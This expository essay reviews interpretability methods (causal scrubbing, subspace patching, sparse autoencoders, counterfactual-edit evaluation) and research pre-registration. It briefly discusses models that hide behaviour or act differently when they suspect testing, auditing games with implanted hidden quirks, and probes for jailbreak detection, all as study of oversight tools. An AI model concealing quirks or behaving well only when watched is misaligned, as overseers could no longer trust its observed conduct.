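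The *partial necessity* test removes the candidate circuit and checks whether this does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four published circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit failed.

Oddly, in the same test, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit for the indirect object and greater-than tasks. This happened when removed components were replaced with values from corrupted inputs, but not when they were replaced with zeros, possibly because a model with everything replaced processes the corrupted sentence, while a model with only the circuit replaced processes a mixture of two sentences, which could be worse than either. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge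 it.

The published circuits are therefore far better than random ones but still contain unnecessary parts. The researchers could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20 percent in the indirect object circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model. The tests take little compute, since the team's software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one A5000 graphics card.

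### Causal scrubbing and the loss it recovers

Shi and colleagues test which edges a circuit contains, but not what each part computes. Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing, which tests both. If the hypothesis is that a component only computes whether a number is greater than 3, then its output for 5 should be interchangeable with its output for 8. The researcher therefore replaces the component's output with its output for a random input that has the same answer to the greater-than-3 question. If the hypothesis is that a component is irrelevant, she can use its output for any input. She makes all the permitted swaps at once and measures the model's average loss (its prediction error). If the hypothesis is correct, the loss should stay about the same.

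She then converts the result to a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model).

L_model is the model's ordinary loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is its loss after shuffling the correct answers so that they no longer match the model's outputs. A perfect hypothesis scores 100 percent, and the hypothesis that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs scores 0. The score can also be negative or exceed 100 percent.

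The choice of L_random has a large effect on the score. Chan and colleagues use shuffled answers because they want to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, and they note that the resulting loss is higher than that of a sensible guess made with no information. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, with equally many of each, and always gives the right answer a probability of 99 percent. Its loss is 0.01. When the answers are shuffled, it is confidently wrong half the time, and its loss rises to 2.31. A model that always answers "50 percent" has a loss of 0.69 and would therefore recover

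(2.31 − 0.69) / (2.31 − 0.01) ≈ 70 percent.

A scrubbed model that has lost all its information can score 70 percent on loss recovered if its predictions also become less confident. Researchers who report loss recovered should also report the score of a constant guess.

Averaging creates another problem. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small artificial programs with known workings. In one experiment, the program adds four digits in a certain order, and the hypotheses cover all 24 possible orders. The method works well here, since the correct hypothesis has a loss of zero and the loss rises as the proposed order gets further from the true one.

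In another experiment, the task is to add up a list whose last entry is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The program adds every entry but then adds 2 by mistake, so its average absolute error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last entry. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces that entry with a random one, which has three possible results:

- In half of the cases, the new entry is the same as the old one, and the error stays at 2.
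- In a quarter, +1 becomes −1. This lowers the sum by 2, which cancels the mistaken 2, and the error falls to 0.
- In the last quarter, −1 becomes +1, and the error rises to 4.

The average is still 2. With shuffled answers, the error is 6, so the loss recovered is (6 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 100 percent, even though the hypothesis is false. The post calls this *cancellation*. It is more likely when the model performs poorly, because a swap can then improve some answers and worsen others.

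A simpler example in the post shows how much the method depends on L_random, the loss with shuffled answers. The task is to report whether two bits differ. The program always returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. The program's loss, the scrubbed loss and L_random are all about 0.5. The post counts this as 100 percent recovered, but the formula gives zero divided by zero. The program does no better than chance, so there is no performance for a hypothesis to explain.

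Looking at individual inputs reveals the cancellation. In the list example, the swaps change half of the program's outputs by 2, so the average absolute change is 1 even though the average loss stays the same. One can also search for the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst, an option raised in the comments on the post. If the swaps always set the last entry to +1, the average error is 3, and the loss recovered falls to 75 percent.

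One objection in that discussion to comparing individual outputs was that they contain random noise, and a good explanation of a model's average performance shouldn't be penalized for leaving it out. The reply was that a part with no average effect on one dataset may be important on another. Comparing averages may be enough if the researcher only wants to explain the average loss on one dataset, but if she claims to know how the model produces its answers, she should check them one at a time.

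Even a perfect causal scrubbing score on every input is consistent with several explanations. If the hypothesis treats part of the model as a single step that sorts a list, causal scrubbing can't show which sorting method that part uses. To find out, a researcher would have to split the step into smaller ones and test those. *Criterion I5* goes too far in claiming that causal scrubbing controls for all confounds along the model's pathways at once, because cancellation alone can keep the test from detecting a false hypothesis.

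### The dispute over subspace patching

Patching can also target a single direction within a component. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, A and B, and changes B's activation only along a direction v:

patched activation = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) v.

If the model then answers B as if it were A, she may conclude that v carries the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that this conclusion can be wrong even when the patch works as intended.

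Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit varies with the input but is *disconnected*, because its output weight is 0. The second could affect the output but is *dormant*, because its value is always 0. Only the third transmits the input to the output.

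Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the patch works perfectly without changing the third unit. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and patching along this direction uses that difference to activate the second unit.

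Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Earlier work had found that one group of attention heads detects which name is repeated and passes its position to later heads, and that the layer 8 MLP, between the two groups, contributes little. This MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. The researchers used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. They trained one direction in the MLP and another in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

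The metric is the percentage by which each patch reduces the model's preference for the correct name. At 0 percent the patch has no effect on this preference, and above 100 percent the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
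| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if the three main heads that use the signal can't read it. Removing the disconnected part hardly changes the effect of the residual stream direction, but it eliminates most of the effect of the MLP direction. Replacing all of the MLP's activations even increased the model's confidence in the right name slightly. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one.

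In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, agree that such directions are common. They object to calling them illusions because they consider the directions facts about how networks represent information.

Their main argument uses the same three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues consider the third unit an obviously faithful direction, but it fails their own test. The output stays the same when the third unit rises by 2 and the second falls by 1, because the two effects cancel. The direction (0, 0, 1) is therefore partly disconnected. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has only 20 percent of the original effect, so patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

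Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often share a signal, so one that reliably supplies almost half of the shift is important even if it can't change the answer alone. In a second experiment, they looked for directions that make a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and trained each one on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction might only copy the other input's answer, and say it should have been tested on new facts.

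The reply shows that losing the disconnected part does not prove an illusion, but it does not explain why a random MLP also contains a working direction. If a random MLP contains one, finding one in the trained MLP is very weak evidence that the MLP learned to carry the signal. Makelov and colleagues admit that the data would also fit a trained MLP containing two meaningful signals that normally cancel. They think this is unlikely, partly because their argument predicts a working direction in almost every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be strange if all those MLPs took part in the communication.

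No experiment on the three-unit network can determine which direction is real, because, as Makelov and colleagues show, the illusory direction has the role of the faithful one after the hidden units are rotated. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components, so their argument depends on treating components as meaningful units.

The two groups agree more on practice. Both find that the name's position is easy to patch in the residual stream after layer 8, where Wu and colleagues' trained direction changed about 70 percent of answers. A researcher who uses DAS can search there first, test the direction on names and sentences held out from training, and patch the whole component for comparison. If she still believes one MLP carries the signal, she should randomise that MLP's weights and repeat the search.

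### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

DAS belongs to a framework called *causal abstraction*, which defines exactly what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The researcher needs an *alignment map* between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, such as "the repeated name came first". The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as making the matching change in the network.

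Most researchers use only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted, under assumptions they consider reasonable. A successful alignment using an unrestricted map would therefore reveal nothing about the network.

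A lookup table gives a rough idea of why. Suppose every input produces a different activation at some layer. A sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activation and look up the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. To change a variable, it looks up an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map computes the whole algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer, which a network with random weights can often do.

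Restricting the map to linear functions prevents most of this, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. If they don't, a linear map can miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much more complexity to allow. They conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how networks encode information.

A linear map can also succeed too easily, as the direction in the random MLP shows. The researcher needs to choose the type of map in advance, fit it on one set of inputs and test it on another. A lookup table fails on new inputs, but a flexible map might pass by learning to compute the algorithm itself. To check, she can fit the same type of map to networks with random weights, as she would for a probe. If it aligns with them about as well as with the trained network, the alignment is no evidence that training produced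 the algorithm.

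## Comparing interpretability tools with simple alternatives

A feature can beat every random control and still do worse than something much simpler. Suppose the French feature outperforms thousands of random directions on held-out text. A researcher who wants to find French passages could instead search for twenty common French words, which takes a minute to set up and may well work better. Random controls show whether a method has picked up anything at all, but to find out whether it is worth using, she has to compare it with the simplest alternative that works well.

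### Constant guesses and clusters

The simplest alternative is to give the same answer every time. Suppose a tool uses a model's activations to predict whether the model suspects it is being tested. The model does suspect this in 10 of 100 transcripts. The tool flags 10 transcripts, 4 of them correctly, and is also right about 84 of the transcripts it doesn't flag, so its accuracy is 88 percent. Flagging 10 transcripts at random would give 82 percent accuracy on average, with a less than 1 percent chance of flagging 4 or more correctly. The tool therefore beats chance, but it does worse than answering "no" for every transcript, which gives 90 percent accuracy.

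That doesn't make the tool useless, since it found four cases and the constant guess found none. Accuracy is a poor metric when one answer is so common. AUROC avoids this problem because any constant guess scores 0.5, however common each answer is.

For an SAE's explained variance, a quick baseline is *k-means clustering*. The algorithm sorts the activations into k groups and replaces each activation with the average of its group, called a centroid. The score is

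explained variance = 1 − (sum of ‖x − c(x)‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where c(x) is the centroid nearest to x and x̄ is the average of all activations. This is roughly an SAE that may use only one feature per token. In an informal weekend experiment on Pythia-70M, with 4,096 or 16,384 clusters, k-means explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance. Basic SAEs do about as well on this model, and better ones often exceed 90 percent. The first version of the result was higher because it used a different definition of explained variance, and readers spotted this when they tried to reproduce it. One of them also tried GPT-2 and got about 87 percent for k-means and 95 percent for an SAE with 32 active features.

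So an SAE that explains 85 percent of the variance may have done little more than group similar tokens. But the k-means score needs a null model too. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions. If they were pure noise, spread evenly over all 512, the best possible set of 16,384 centroids could explain at most

1 − 16,384^(−2/512) ≈ 4 percent.

A score above 70 percent therefore means that the activations either form real clusters or vary mostly along a few directions. Running k-means on random data with the same covariance as the activations would help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter got 70 to 85 percent on random data, but warned that the code was unchecked. They did not consider the whole experiment evidence for or against SAEs.

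### Predicting what an edited prompt will do

The natural baseline for a tool that is supposed to explain why a model did something is a careful reader who sees only the text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues at Anthropic and its fellows programme made this comparison in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Nobody knows the true causes of most model behaviour, so they evaluated explanations indirectly, by testing whether a tool helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different.

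In one of the researchers' cases, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). Despite the parameter names, randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the researchers' software changed only the parameter names, to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

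Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), produces such cases automatically in four steps:

1. It runs the model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question that detects it. The question stays fixed from then on.
3. An agent built on the same model edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs under each edit, again with 30 responses.
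4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline discards the weak cases.

The researchers turned these experiments into *counterfactual claims* that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. With 30 responses on each side, the standard error of the difference is at most 13 points, so a change of 50 points is very unlikely to be noise. They also reran every edit and kept only the claims that held up, about 90 percent. The false claims are not easy to spot, because each comes from a hypothesis the agent thought worth testing.

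For Gemma, this left 682 true and 612 false claims, so always answering "true" would be right 53 percent of the time. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and one claim and gave the probability that the claim was true. This is the *transcript-only baseline*. Other predictors got the same material and could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations.
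- A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) writes a free-form description of an activation.
- The SAE tool lists the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with a description of each.

The predictors could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The study therefore does not test steering or patching. The table gives the AUROC on the Gemma claims for Opus and two other predictors.

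| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the baseline with any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same on a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more or fewer tool calls, or more tokens per call, changed Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004 relative to the baseline, and every 95 percent interval included zero. The researchers had another model spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

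Low power is not a good explanation for the failure to detect an improvement. With 1,294 claims, a single AUROC of 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.012, and comparing two predictors on the same claims is usually more precise than that suggests. An improvement of 0.04 would probably have shown up. How much improvement was possible is harder to estimate, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without running them. It would help to run a positive control by building a fake tool that outputs the true cause in, say, a tenth of the cases and checking that the predictor's score rises.

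The Opus calls for each evaluation run cost about $3,300.

### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did use what they read, since each tool changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 8 to 16 percent of the claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. With the NLA, more than 80 percent of these changes were to "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims, so overall accuracy dropped by about two points.

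Karvonen and colleagues attribute the result to the tools leaving out causal links. Each claim says that something in the prompt causes a behaviour. The tools usually described both, but both were already in the transcript the predictor used. The NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. It contained weaker clues for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones, so the clues carried some information. But adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001, which suggests that the predictor was already using the same information from the transcript.

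The NLA's output was sometimes misleading. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared once in the prompt, as a default value in an unrelated tool, and changing that default removed the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers many times. Given those descriptions, the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter, although it had identified the default as the source of the name when it worked without the NLA.

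The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier *auditing games*, in which researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden quirk and measure whether a tool helps an investigator find it. This training tends to leave traces unrelated to the prompt. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for example, the investigator can look for a concept that is active at the start of its reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. That strategy fails when the cause of the behavior is an ordinary part of the prompt, as with max and min. The games may therefore have measured how conspicuous an implanted quirk is. In at least one of them, plain semantic search was also a strong baseline.

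It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because anyone with access to the model can run the edited prompt. In the comments on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, calls it a fair test that made him think less of the tools, but not a test of the strongest case for them. He expects them to be most useful where experiments on the prompt are impractical. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it has recognised, without saying so, that it is being tested. Checking this with prompts would require a convincing scenario in which the model could kill someone, which is very hard to write.

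Anthropic uses such tools for questions like this in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. On the company's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these case studies don't compare the tool with someone who reads only the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the tool added. They recommend treating causal claims based on a tool's output as "suggestive evidence" until the tool beats that baseline on questions with checkable answers. That seems to me the minimum, since the comparison takes only one more model call per case.

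The team applied the same reasoning to self-knowledge. After training on about 24,000 claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B became much better at predicting how edits would affect it. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, and the reverse was also true. Without the second model as a baseline, the improvement could have been mistaken for introspection. Li and colleagues had earlier found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on a narrower task, so it is still unclear whether models can predict themselves better than other models can.

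### The comparisons of 2025

Similar results a year earlier had changed what some groups worked on. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on raw activations. The team used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting ungrammatical sentences or front-page headlines, mainly on Gemma-2-9B.

To give the simple alternatives a fair chance, one study compared two toolkits. The first contained five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, all applied to raw activations. The second contained the same five plus probes on SAE features. For each task, the study selected the method from each toolkit that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. Selecting on the test data would have guaranteed that the larger toolkit did at least as well, because it included every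 method in the smaller one.

With plenty of data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers also found no meaningful improvement in conditions where they expected SAEs to help, such as having as few as two training examples or very unequal classes. In a direct comparison using wrong labels, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression. SAE probes often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French.

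The strength of the baseline made a large difference. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2 percent of the time. This rose to 19.6 percent when the probes could use the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text while the baselines still saw only the last token. Once the baselines could also draw on the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they looked hard for a good baseline, even though they had wanted SAEs to win.

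*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting concepts and for steering. It uses the automatic labels of public SAEs as its source of concepts, with 500 concepts for each of four places in two Gemma models and 144 generated training examples per concept. For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply that fails on any of them scores close to zero.

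| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

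Counting words requires no access to the model's activations, yet it beat the SAE features by a wide margin. Most of that gap came from choosing features by their labels, since a feature chosen with the training examples did as well as counting words. Choosing features with the examples did not help with steering, though, where a prompt scored more than five times as high as SAE features chosen either way.

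The detection scores have a weakness that favours the trained methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages that contained a concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary passages that did not. A method trained on these examples could partly learn to recognise which model wrote a passage. The evaluation also included harder passages without the concept, also written by GPT-4o-mini, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

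Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task that is directly useful for safety, detecting harmful requests that users disguise with jailbreaks. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and one on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Retraining the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded some relevant information.

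In a 2025 post, the team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. It cited its own results and the studies on probing and steering, and argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing wins over baselines should not be so hard to find. The same post says SAEs contain far more structure than expected by chance, but this does not show that they outperform simpler methods.

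Later work has improved the steering results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled SAE features by matching them to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They report steering scores close to LoRA's, though still below prompting. Part of the gain may come from selection. They kept only the 50 best matches that also passed a filter for likely steering ability, and tuned the strength separately for each feature, while LoRA's reference score is an average over concepts sampled without such a filter. A fair comparison would require training LoRA on the same concepts. Their result does show that well-chosen features can steer better than the AxBench results suggested.

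### Discovering unknown concepts

All these tests favour supervised methods in one respect, because the researcher already knew what to look for. A linear probe for harmful requests needs labelled examples of them, whereas an SAE needs no labels and might reveal something nobody had thought to label. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures and suggesting hypotheses.

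SAE features have revealed problems in datasets. The DeepMind team used them to find formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets, that a probe could have relied on. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text repeatedly failed to match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and many of the mismatched sentences turned out to be mislabeled. Another feature, which separated human from AI-written text, fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop.

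Logistic regression on raw activations also exposed both of those problems. But the team ran it after finding them with the SAE, and recognising a known problem is easier than discovering it. On the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE feature gave the right answer more often than logistic regression did, perhaps because logistic regression had learned from the wrong labels. These results don't show whether the researchers would have found the problems without an SAE.

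Karvonen and colleagues tried a more direct baseline for discovery, though for NLAs rather than SAEs. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. In one, a model kept giving a wrong answer even though it had reached the right one in its reasoning, apparently because it had memorised the wrong answer in training. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for five guesses at the cause. In all four cases, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time.

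This weakens the claim that the tool was needed to think of these causes. Still, there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have hinted at them. Guessing also works only when someone has already noticed the behaviour, so it can't replace scanning a million transcripts for new ones.

A proper test would have two teams search the same transcripts for the same length of time, without knowing what they contain. One team would have the SAE, and the other would have the transcripts, a language model to suggest hypotheses, semantic search, and k-means clusters of the activations, which, like the SAE, need no labels. A third team could use an SAE with frozen random parts, to check whether any benefit depends on what the SAE learned. Each team would submit the same number of hypotheses, and someone else would test them all by editing prompts and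 running the model, as in CHIVE.

Each team's score should be the number of its confirmed findings that the other team missed. Suppose each team submits 50 hypotheses, and 20 of the SAE team's and 15 of the other team's are confirmed, with 12 in common. The SAE team then scores 8 and the other team scores 3. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23 percent of the time, so the test would need several times as many hypotheses to tell them apart. A few hundred investigations are affordable at CHIVE's cost of one to two dollars each.

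## Registered families of hypotheses and the record of their failures

A researcher can run every control described so far and still mislead her readers by choosing what to report. If she tests six hypotheses about her French feature and writes up only the one that passed, readers can't learn about the other five from a random baseline. *Pre-registration* makes such selective reporting harder, even by accident. The researcher records the hypothesis, the test, and the criteria for passing and failing, with a date, before she sees the data. A *hypothesis family* is a set of related hypotheses that she registers and reports together, including those that fail.

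### A family of three

Each hypothesis in a family needs six entries in the record: the claim, the measure, the null, the pass threshold, the fail threshold and the status. The status is *supported* if the result meets the pass threshold, *refuted* if it meets the fail threshold, and *open* otherwise.

Suppose the researcher found her French feature in old data and now wants to test it on new text. She registers three claims.

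| Member | Claim | Measure | Null | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The feature separates French from English better than a lucky random direction | AUROC on 500 new passages, minus the null's average | Winners of 999 searches over random directions | 0.05 |
| Use | The model relies on the feature for French | Extra prediction error on French, compared with English, after she removes the feature | Removing similar features unrelated to French | 0.02 |
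| Specificity | The feature responds to French and not just to accented letters | AUROC for French against Spanish on 500 new passages | Shuffled labels | 0.70 |

To pass, a result must reach its threshold and be statistically significant after a correction for three tests. It fails if its whole 95 percent interval lies below the threshold.

She uses Holm's method for the correction. She sorts the three p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05. She stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and neither that hypothesis nor any remaining ones pass.

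| Member | Result (95% interval) | p | Holm level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.004 | 0.0167 | supported |
| Use | 0.030 (−0.001 to 0.061) | 0.030 | 0.025 | open |
| Specificity | 0.53 (0.48 to 0.58) | 0.12 | not reached | refuted |

Her feature detects French, but it barely distinguishes French from Spanish, so "French feature" is the wrong name for it. The second claim would have passed if she had tested it alone, but it misses its Holm level. She can't call it refuted, because its interval still includes effects above 0.02.

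Holm's method keeps the chance of any false pass in the family at or below 5 percent. Suppose k of the m hypotheses are false. At most m − k true ones can come before the first false one in the sorted list, so its level is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of k p-values falls below 0.05/k by luck is at most 5 percent, even if the tests are correlated. If the p-value for use had been 0.021, it would have passed under Holm but missed Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0167. (Neither method limits false refutations, so a careful researcher might use wider intervals for those.)

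Effect-size thresholds matter as much as p-values. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether language models obey an instruction to answer only when their probability of being right exceeds a stated threshold. Moon ran six tests at Holm-corrected significance levels from 0.0083 to 0.05, and five detected an effect. In one of those five, the prompt told the model how likely its answer was to be correct. A model that strictly followed the rule would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The average was 0.037, with a p-value below 0.001. Moon had decided beforehand that an upper bound below 0.10 would count as a "clear no", and the upper bound was 0.039, so the result was a clear no, although a reader who saw only the p-value would have concluded the opposite.

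A threshold also has to be one the result could miss. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds for a full explanation of a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. McCann argues that a claim that misses such a threshold "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". The explanation was a rewritten copy of the trained model, so it met the threshold for matching weights by construction. Two other thresholds compared measured effects with predictions that a mathematical identity makes equal to them. Only the fourth was a real test, and the model missed it, with a mismatch 1.74 times the allowed value. McCann acknowledges all this. A null column in the register would have exposed the problem earlier, because no null model could have failed the other three.

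### What to do with an open result

A researcher can easily avoid giving up a failed hypothesis by marking it "open". To prevent this, she can record what would settle the question alongside the status. For the claim about use, she might allow one more test on four times as much new text, with the same threshold and significance level. This would reduce the standard error from 0.016 to 0.008. If the true effect is 0.03, the new test will support the claim about nine times in ten. If the true effect is zero, the test will refute the claim about seven times in ten. If the result is still open, she can at least say how small the effect must be.

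Adding hypotheses to the family can protect a failed idea in much the same way. After the specificity claim fails, she might propose that the feature detects French news, then Canadian French, then French in long passages. If every hypothesis she tries is false and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes exceeds one half after 14 attempts. If she reports only one that passes, the original idea will seem to have survived.

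A researcher may well have good reasons to propose a new version of a refuted claim. To keep the record accurate, she leaves the refuted claim in place, names the new one as its successor and counts both in the same family. If she doesn't know how many versions there will be, she can test the first at a significance level of 0.025, the second at 0.0125, and keep halving the level so that the total never exceeds 0.05. After five failures, the next version needs a p-value below 0.0008, so at some point it makes more sense to drop the idea.

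Researchers also notice effects they never planned to test. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) lets a researcher promote each of these once to a new registered family. She then measures the effect again on fresh outputs, and the outputs in which she first noticed it do not count. If she could make a second and third attempt, the chance of passing by luck would grow with each one, as it does for the variants of the French claim.

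İşcan applied this to small language models that write code. A common practice is to show such a model its failed program and ask for a repair. The registered run covered 290 combinations of model and task in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Starting from scratch solved 25 that a retry with the failed code did not, and the retry solved 7 that starting from scratch did not (Holm-adjusted p = 0.0021). But the rule required fresh outputs, not fresh tasks, so the run can't show that the effect holds for other tasks. Another effect in the study reversed in a small sample of different tasks. For an SAE feature, the equivalent of fresh tasks would be new text, and ideally a second SAE as well.

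### Three registered studies from 2026

The largest of the three records comes from *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026), which studies how a language model with 11.5 million parameters can learn a grammatical rule and then lose it. The model learned to prefer "she" to "he" after the words "Sue cried because". It was right on 94 percent of test items after 925 training steps and on almost none by step 3,500, even though the training text still contained evidence for the rule. Li and Sreedhar conclude that the more common "he" displaced it.

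They had registered 42 predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were *unscoreable*, meaning that the measurement or the intervention did not meet one of its preconditions. In one experiment, they deliberately destroyed the rule by changing "she" to "he" after girls' names in a share of the training text. At the middle of three doses, the change also damaged unrelated skills in two of three training runs, so they voided the verdict on a prediction that would otherwise have counted as correct. Because they had fixed the preconditions in advance, they couldn't use them to void only their failures.

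The pair also registered seven *falsifiers*, results that would count against a whole line of argument, and two of these occurred. One was a single run that contradicted a prediction about every model trained on web text. The other came from an attempt to restore the lost rule by adding supporting sentences to the training text. The rule did not return in any valid run, even with up to three times the density of supporting sentences at which it survives in a corpus of children's stories. In case the sentences had come too late in training, the pair registered an amendment to put them all before the point of collapse, dated after the first verdict and before any of the new runs. This also failed in all three runs.

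Some of the 22 passes are less informative than others. One prediction was that a tiny dose of supporting sentences would not restore the rule, and another was that a late dose would not. No dose restored it, so both predictions would have passed whatever the reason. The record is more informative when read by group. All three scored predictions about the first attempt to destroy the rule passed, while predictions about restoring it account for four of the failures. Both ranking predictions from a theory about how often a rule must occur to survive also failed. Li and Sreedhar later found that their counter had missed many of the relevant names, and a simpler count seemed to fit better. They did not claim this as a success, but left it to be tested on a set of training runs whose results nobody has yet examined. They have already registered the predictions and will score those runs once.

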